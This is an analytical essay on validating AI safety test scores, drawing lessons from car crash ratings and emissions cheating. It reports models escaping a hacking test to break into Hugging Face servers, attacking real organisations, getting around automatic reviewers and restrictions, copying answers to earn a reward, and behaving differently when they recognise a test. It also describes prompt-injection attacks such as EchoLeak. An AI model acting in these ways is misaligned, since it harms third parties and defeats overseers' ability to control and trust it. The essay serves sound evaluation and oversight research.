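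Prompt injection is a more telling comparison because both OpenAI and an outside company, Gray Swan, tested for it. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also tests them with it. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public contests and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a fall by a factor of about three.

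Both tests showed an improvement, but it was much larger against the kind of attacker that OpenAI trains with. We would expect this difference if part of the gain were specific to GPT-Red. It isn't proof, because Gray Swan selected its attacks and counted success differently, and repeated attempts may keep hitting the same few weaknesses.

Developers can also limit a test to recent items. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws that had become public in the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder, but the old test had also made the two models look far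 closer. Prior exposure would make a model look more dangerous than it is on ExploitBench, which measures a dangerous ability, but safer than it is on a test of refusals.

### The test that followed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to measure whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was extremely difficult or impossible. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a way to get the answers by attacking something outside the assignment. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

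The result is dramatic, but a test modelled on one product's failure tends to make the next product look safer than it is. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a clarification to the system card, saying it had not trained the model on exercises with planted targets built to match the test or recreate the incident. The training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test was meant to show whether the effect of that training carried over. If that is right, the zero is evidence of something broader than memorised good behaviour. OpenAI also cautioned that a test with only two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks.

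Sol's measured rate of attempts depended on the version of the test. The system card reports 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, and the rate was 59.6% in an updated version of the test. Astra made no attempts in any of the cases.

OpenAI built two related tests only after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. In one, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs while Astra never did. In the other, the model met a warning or an access restriction during an ordinary office task, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the second result shows that the zero on the hacking test did not extend to every kind of restriction.

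The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra under conditions closer to the original incident. It simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500. The runs were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so it might behave differently in a real system.

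The institute's test may have been more likely to provoke attacks than OpenAI's, so Astra's 12% on the first and zero on the second don't show that it is safe only on OpenAI's test. To find out how far an improvement carries over, testers have to run both the old and the new model on both tests. Astra's 12% would be a large improvement if Sol had attacked in 60% of the institute's runs, but no improvement if Sol had also attacked in 12%. OpenAI's account of the institute's work gives no figure for Sol. It does give figures for both models on a test by Apollo Research, in which a model had a motive to falsify data. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

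The incident also led OpenAI to a case similar to Daihatsu's cheating, except that the model did the cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a training task in which an agent was supposed to recreate a program. The agent obtained the original program, copied the answer and received a reward for success. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought it had done the task properly. To catch this kind of cheating, the developer has to check how the model reached the answer, much as Daihatsu's investigators compared the official records with the tests behind them.

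Monitoring what models do can reveal such behaviour before anyone has thought to test for it, provided someone acts on the signs. In late June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by its agents, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

### Changing one condition at a time

Lie and Tingvall's curves compared cars across a range of severities. An AI developer can similarly change one feature of a test in steps and measure the failure rate at each step. OpenAI did this for dots, agents built on Astra that keep working for long periods, by giving Astra simulated deadlines of four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours and one year. The model tried to get around a warning in 17.2%, 15.4%, 15.4% and 15.0% of runs, respectively, so a longer deadline did not make the problem worse. OpenAI suggests that the one-year figure may be low because the model engaged less with the task.

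The number of tasks in a series mattered much more. OpenAI gave dots several related tasks in a row and checked whether they kept within the limits of each one. It found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of cases with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. It found no severe violations in either case. A test with five intervening tasks would therefore have understated how often moderate violations occur for someone who uses an agent all day, just as a passing score at one speed is weak evidence of how a car would perform in a much faster crash.

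A developer can't try every combination of deadline, task length and tool. But testing a few values of each of the conditions that vary most in real use would show whether a good score holds across a range or only at the single point the developer chose.

### What a changed test costs

If a test changes regularly, as Euro NCAP's does, manufacturers have less to gain from designing for its details. Testing more body sizes, as Euro NCAP does under its 2026 rules, has a similar effect. IIHS raised the energy of its side crash test by 82% after finding that people were still dying in more severe crashes. But evidence that the old test was valid does not automatically apply to the new one.

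Automatic emergency braking halves police-reported front-to-rear crashes, but IIHS acknowledges that it has yet to document that cars rated good in the braking test it introduced in 2024 avoid more crashes than cars rated poor. The same is true of its ratings for pedestrian braking, a test it has changed twice since 2019. Validation is slow because crashes take years to accumulate. The study of driver deaths came 11 years after IIHS introduced the driver-side small overlap test, and nobody appears to have published one for the passenger side.

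AI developers could revalidate a test much faster, at least against misbehaviour rates. Williams and colleagues needed only two weeks of traffic to check their forecasts for GPT-5.4. But developers also change their tests much faster, which hinders revalidation. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to score the forecasts it had made in April.

Changes to a test's scoring can also need validation. Longer answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, so a model could raise its score by padding. OpenAI now subtracts points for answers above 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. This adjustment lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 on the professional version of the test, where its answers averaged 3,818 characters. On the main version, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its adjusted score was lower, at 53.2 compared with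 57.0. OpenAI noted that such short answers lay outside the range it had used to set the adjustment, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects worse advice.

When a test changes, running the old and new versions side by side for a while makes it easier to compare results across the change. IIHS kept its original moderate overlap test until 2024, two years after it introduced the updated one, so researchers can compare the two sets of ratings for the same vehicles. When OpenAI updated its alignment tests in September 2026, it reran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the new versions. The rate at which Sol tried to get around the automatic reviewer rose from 5% to 7.3%, although the model's name had not changed. Comparing a newer model's result on the updated test with Sol's old 5% would have understated the improvement.

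## Systems that recognise the test

A car's body crumples the same way in a laboratory as on a road if the impact is the same, but engine software can work differently in the two places. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory the car drives on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls fully when the readings matched a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

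Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by 2014 without knowing about the software. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The road test at first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times.

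A product that detects a test poses a different problem from one designed to fit it. The Toyota RAV4's passenger side was as weak in the laboratory as on the road, so IIHS could expose the weakness by moving the barrier to that side. A product that recognises tests might pass the altered test too.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote its software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which, after reinforcement learning (training by reward), models more often mentioned that they were being tested, even when the training was meant only to make them more capable. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few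 months.

### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They searched the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would check or grade the work. The replayed conversations in the table come from deployment simulation.

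| Measure | Alignment tests | Capability tests | Real traffic | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 62–76% | 0.8–29% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The first row shows how often GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. The copy had the whole transcript, including the answer, and was asked directly where the transcript came from. GPT-5.2 was not asked this during the task and may not have considered it, so the first row may overstate how often it recognised a test at the time. The second row probably understates this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The share of alignment tests that GPT-5.2 recognised at the time could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly all.

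The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That isn't directly comparable with the 26.8% for GPT-5.2, an older model, because the tests were different and considering a possibility is weaker than asserting it. The 96% would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often Mythos 5.2 considers the same possibility in real use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently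 in one.

Measures of evaluation awareness aren't interchangeable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

### The effect on a forecast

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't think it is being tested and in 0.1% when it does. If it takes a share s of cases for tests, its overall misbehaviour rate is

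s × 0.1% + (1 − s) × 1%

A hypothetical model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts when it identifies them as a test and 1% when it does not. In a test that it recognises 99% of the time, its overall rate of harmful responses is 0.099% + 0.01%, or 0.109%. In real use, which it mistakes for a test 5% of the time, the rate is 0.005% + 0.95%, or 0.955%. The real rate is almost nine times the test rate, even if the prompts are representative and the grader makes no mistakes.

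Using 99% means assuming that the model recognises tests during the task as well as GPT-5.2's copy did afterwards, which is close to the worst case. But the size of the error depends at least as much on how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The table keeps the 1% rate for an unsuspecting model and varies the rate for a suspecting one.

| Misbehaviour when the model suspects a test | Result of the test | Rate in real use | Real rate divided by test result |
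|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.109% | 0.955% | 8.8 |
| 0.5% | 0.505% | 0.975% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.05% | 0.5 |

In the third row, the model recognises almost every test, but the forecast is still exact. In the last row, the model behaves worse when it recognises a test, so the test overstates the problem.

Awareness can also distort comparisons between models. If an older model had the same two rates as in the first row, 1% and 0.1%, but recognised only half of the tests, it would misbehave in 0.55% of test cases, against 0.109% for its successor. The developer would report a fivefold improvement, although the two models would misbehave equally often in real use if they mistook it for a test at the same rate.

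### Does behaviour change?

The simplest evidence comes from comparing how a model behaves when it mentions a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. *SayDo* (2026) did this for models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful. Or the most blatant hazards may have both looked like tests and been the easiest to refuse, in which case the suspicion needn't have changed anything. *SayDo* found that such suspicions had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that the correct response to a simulated evaluation might be to refuse, then poured the liquid after deciding that it was probably meant to.

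To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what the model believes without changing the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated about 40% less often than Fable 5.1 without the line and 87% less often with it, so a test that included the line would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

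That line announces a test and also reveals that the test is about behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried to separate the two at OpenAI. In their tests, an agent on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Stating only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's purpose changed the success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong.

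Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the tests' purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks someone is testing its persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use. The real decisions were similar to the test ones but not the same, so some of the gap may be because the tests were harder. Still, the result is the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern, and it is some evidence that the case in the last row of the table above occurs in practice.

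*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found a similar split in Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a safety benchmark called FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. To check whether these beliefs affected the answers, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted remarks expressing one belief or the other into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 remarks moved compliance in the expected direction. A developer who counted only mentions of testing would have combined two beliefs with opposite effects.

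This may help explain why earlier experiments disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found voiced awareness had little causal effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusal rates on FORTRESS for another open model, Kimi K2.5. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated.

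### Changing the signal inside the model

Experiments that insert remarks can't study awareness that never appears in a model's text. Researchers have therefore tried "steering", which strengthens or weakens a pattern of internal activity that they associate with recognising a test.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied steering to Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Strengthening the pattern linked to test awareness cut the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, but weakening it changed almost nothing. The study takes the second result as a sign that awareness had not been making the model look less biased. That is reasonable for this test, where words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered responses. But there may have been very little awareness to remove, so the result gives no reassurance about tests that a model recognises nearly every time.

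Anthropic got a different result when it audited one of its own models. The company reported, in a system card passage quoted by Ivanov, that suppressing one of the model's internal signals of being tested led to moderately more misaligned behaviour. Random changes of the same sort had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

Neither experiment proves that awareness caused the change. A pattern that is active during safety tests might also represent danger or a readiness to refuse, in which case steering would alter the behaviour directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the need to distinguish recognising an evaluation from mentioning it and from acting on it.

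Anthropic has since tried to measure the last of these. An automated investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated audits, and a grader scored how strongly that activity pointed to awareness of a test. The score reached 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness seemed to shape a specific choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the audit's results for awareness, and the 43% share is consistent with any row of the table above.

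### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

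Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. But it also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people, so misreading the situation can't fully explain the attacks.

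Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismissed those cases as unrealistic would have missed a warning of what happened in July. The small share of real use that a model mistakes for a test may also be unsafe. In the calculation above, the model behaved best in that 5% of use, but a model that takes more risks when it believes nothing is real could behave worst there.

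### What realistic prompts can fix

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that GPT-5.2's copy relied on. The copy labelled replayed and real conversations as tests at nearly the same rate, so by the earlier formula awareness would hardly distort a forecast, even if it changes behaviour. But Williams and colleagues made this comparison by having GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and it might notice the switch. The GPT-5.4 forecast involved such a switch and gives no sign that the model noticed. It predicted that the model would voice awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 2.2.

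The files and tools in an agent's test have to be convincing too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several attempts to achieve this, including giving the tester a real product's standing instructions and tool definitions. Another method, LURE, replays an agent's real work and adds the test request only at the end. In tests of Google's Gemini agents, measured sabotage fell to almost zero when the surroundings were more realistic and there were fewer nudges to misbehave. If unrealistic tests mainly hid bad behaviour, more realism should have revealed more of it. However, the nudges may have been causing much of the sabotage, and because they were reduced as realism increased, the result doesn't show the effect of realism alone.

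Some of the awareness comes from the task itself. To find out whether an agent would sabotage a project, testers have to give it an opportunity. An unguarded opportunity to do something terrible is suspicious even when the files look authentic, and such opportunities are rare in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. If the failure depends on a tool that the old model never had, conversations with that model might not trigger it at all.

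For such cases, developers could at least measure what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. They could run one scenario several times, changing only the information the model gets about the test and its purpose, and publish the misbehaviour rate for each version. A large difference between versions would be a reason to distrust the score, but a small one would be a weaker reason to trust it, because the model may have recognised the test even in the unlabelled version.

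Measuring behaviour after release avoids much of this difficulty, as driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads did. Three cars were enough to find that problem because every drive produces exhaust. But few conversations give a model a real chance to do something catastrophic, so a developer may have to search many millions of them to learn how it behaves in those that do.

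## The records a validation needs

Police, hospitals, insurers and vehicle registries were already keeping the records that researchers later used to validate crash ratings. Police kept them to establish what had happened, hospitals to treat the injured, and insurers to settle claims. None of these organizations answered to the car manufacturers, and few of the people filling in the forms would have known how a car had scored. AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the records that could be used to validate their own safety test scores.

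### The files behind the crash studies

Teoh and Lund used the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, NHTSA's census of fatal crashes in the US. It includes each driver's age and sex, where each victim sat and which part of the vehicle the first impact struck. It leaves out crashes that everyone survived, so Teoh and Lund took their count of all crashes from a second NHTSA file, a national sample of police reports. Neither file includes cars that never crash, but registration counts do. Teoh and Lund got those counts from a private company, R.L. Polk, but they don't show who drives a car or how far.

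Teoh and Lund could combine the three sources because every vehicle has an identification number. They used ten of its characters to identify the make, series and model year of the vehicles in both crash files. That gave them deaths, crashes and registrations for the same 72 groups of vehicles, each with a single set of test results. If police had recorded only the brand, they could not have matched the deaths to the ratings, because a manufacturer can sell one car rated good and another rated poor in the same year.

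Sweden collects more detailed data on injuries. Its STRADA database combines police reports, which describe the circumstances of a crash, with hospital records, in which doctors' diagnoses are coded on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The diagnoses are far more specific than the police's injury categories, so researchers checking Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores could use them to estimate each victim's risk of lasting disability. But fewer cases are recorded in this detail. An early analysis covering 2003 to 2010 included only about 500 pedestrians, and high-scoring cars had struck too few of them to be assessed. STRADA also omits anyone who neither calls the police nor goes to hospital.

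Hospitals usually stop tracking patients once treatment ends. An insurer such as Folksam keeps paying after that, so it learns which injuries become permanent, though only for people who make a claim.

### What outsiders can see of AI harms

The best-known public records of AI harm, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, both take their incidents from news articles (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). These records can alert developers to a kind of harm that no safety test covers. They can't give a rate of harm, because they don't record how much each system is used and the number of entries depends on what journalists notice. If entries about one chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, gained users or drawn more press attention.

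*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines how nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, collect incident reports. Eight of the nine had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Where a database works well, industry and government contribute to it. An American database of dam safety incidents draws on federal programmes and dam engineers, who know about events that newspapers never report. By contrast, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

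News stories also seldom explain why something went wrong. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after the software misidentified a stop sign. A database could easily list both under the same cause. They also describe EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices didn't explain why the model had followed the email's instructions, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

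Developers' production logs contain most of what news reports leave out, including the exact model, the request, the response, the tools the model used and all the conversations in which nothing went wrong. But the logs usually end with the conversation. For example, a log may show that a model advised a patient with a headache to lie down, without showing what happened to the patient afterward.

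Developers also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. If a harm comes to light after three months, the conversation that led to it may be gone. Keeping only the detected violations also biases the surviving record, because the developer deletes the cases its monitors missed.

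Developers publish some reports of misuse of their services, such as fraud or hacking attempts. The case counts in these reports rise when criminals become more active, but also when developers get better at catching them.

Complaints could reveal harms that monitors miss, since a user may be the only person who knows that an answer did damage. Wei and Heim found that not all developers had a channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms didn't always seem to capture what harm had occurred. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI's users can include a conversation's ID with their feedback, and staff can then find the log. This is promising because the ID links a complaint to a particular conversation, much as a vehicle identification number links a crash to a particular vehicle.

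A court case can make private conversations public and produce a detailed examination of what the chatbot contributed. But lawsuits cover a small and unrepresentative sample of harms, because somebody has to notice the harm, blame the AI and find a lawyer. Insurance claims would be more useful, as they were for whiplash, but nobody appears to have published an AI equivalent of Folksam's files. Insurers may not record that AI was involved. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam in which criminals used AI, and an insurer might record a claim for such a loss only as fraud.

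### Reporting laws in December 2026

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The laws mostly cover very serious events, and they were written to warn officials of danger, not to measure how often harm occurs.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains more detailed commitments. A company that signs the code has to report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused a serious disruption of critical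 infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

A separate EU reporting duty will cover AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and the reports will go to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

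Three American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some duties start a year later. The table compares the deadlines.

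| Rules | Deadline | Urgent cases | Reports go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 24 hours, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
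| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The EU code sets a separate deadline for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. In California and New York, the 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

For validation, the deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

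- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

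A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or help with a biological weapon. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definitions.

Most of the harms that AI safety scores are supposed to predict fall outside this list. If a chatbot persuaded one person with a brain haemorrhage to stay at home, its developer would probably not have to report this to California. The break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified either, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says the same break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns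 that future incidents may not be. Californian and European counts for the same year could therefore differ widely even if the models did the same things.

The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies, whereas a driver has no say over whether a death enters the American census. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to qualify. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.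 Until companies and regulators agree on a threshold, a low count of incidents may reflect a narrow reading of the law.

California and New York require the same four things in a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires exposure data or has a separate field for the model's name. The EU code asks for more detail about causes. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, which would help explain an incident but wouldn't show how often such incidents happen.

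Outsiders will see very little of what these reports contain. The public can file reports through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the California Legislature exempted the reports from public-records requests. California will produce a yearly summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. If a summary doesn't name the models involved in incidents, researchers can't compare those incidents with the models' safety scores.

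That is a reasonable design for an alarm, because an official who hears that a model is out of control doesn't need to know how many conversations that week were harmless. But just a few more fields would make the reports useful for validation too. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so Congress may get the chance to add those fields.

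### Crashes per mile without a driver

Self-driving cars are a useful middle case. Like a chatbot, a self-driving car runs on software that one company controls and can change at any time. But its failures often cause crashes, which other people can see.

Wei and Heim point out that autonomous vehicles already have their own reporting mandate. In 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. The order didn't require them to report how far their cars had driven, so the crash reports alone can't show whose cars crash more often.

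Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published its mileage. Its researchers divided crashes by the miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, then compared this crash rate with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile.

It is hard to count the same kind of crash on both sides of such a comparison, because a taxi company may have to report a scrape that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. Suppose a driverless fleet has four crashes per million miles, one of them serious enough for a police report, while human drivers have two police-reported crashes per million miles. The fleet looks twice as dangerous as human drivers if researchers compare all its crashes with the police reports for humans, but half as dangerous if they compare only police-reported crashes.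 Waymo's researchers therefore used outcomes that both sets of records should contain, such as injuries and deployed airbags, and adjusted the human figures for crashes that never reach the police.

Comparisons between AI and its alternatives have the same problem. A developer can monitor every response a medical chatbot gives, but nobody records each time a person gets bad advice from a search engine or a relative.

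Waymo chose to publish its mileage, and a company with a worse record might not. A serious crash would still be hard to leave out, because other drivers, passengers and police officers witness crashes. Data on an AI system's exposure and incidents both come largely from the developer's own logs, so outside checks are more important.

### The minimum record

A record that could validate a safety score needs seven fields. The first six describe a single incident, and the last is a count for the whole period.

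| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and the standing instructions it was using |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and account controls were on |
| Product and task | Where the model was running and what it was doing, such as editing code or answering a health question |
| Severity | The harm done or narrowly avoided, on a fixed scale |
| Contribution | What the model did and what would probably have happened without it |
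| Detection route | Who or what first noticed the incident |
| Exposure | The number of tasks or conversations for the same version, safeguards, product, task and period |

A safety score applies to a particular version of a system, so an incident report that omits the version can't count for or against any score. The model's name alone doesn't identify the version. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who recorded only the model's name would have blamed the model for a fault in its instructions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep a log of every change to the model and the software around it.

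For a similar reason, the records should show which safeguards were on. If a dangerous answer reaches a user because a filter was off, a researcher should compare the incident with a score that the developer measured without the filter.

The right measure of exposure depends on the product and task. Suppose two models each take part in 100 million conversations and each cause 20 incidents, all while editing code. Their incident rates per conversation are the same. But if the first model did one million coding tasks and the second did four million, the first caused 20 incidents per million coding tasks and the second caused 5. A developer that published only its total number of conversations would hide this fourfold difference.

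Records have to grade severity on a scale because a rating can predict one level of harm and miss another. Early Euro NCAP ratings, for example, predicted severe injuries but not whiplash. Near misses are worth recording because they are usually more common than harm and can provide a warning sooner. They should have their own level on the scale. When a better monitor stops an agent just before it deletes a customer's files, a harm becomes a near miss, and a combined count would show no improvement.

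Contribution is the hardest field to fill in. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups: how the developer built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and the errors it made in handling the task. A model may delete the wrong file because it obeyed a hidden instruction in an email or because it misunderstood its user. The harm is the same, but a test of resistance to hidden instructions should predict only the incidents that involved a hidden instruction.

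Investigators also have to judge whether the harm would have happened anyway. They will often be unsure, particularly about people who were already ill or in distress, so the record should allow "probably", "possibly" and "unclear" as answers. They shouldn't know the model's safety score, because a reviewer who expects a model to be safe may be quicker to blame the user. The model's written reasoning can help them, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

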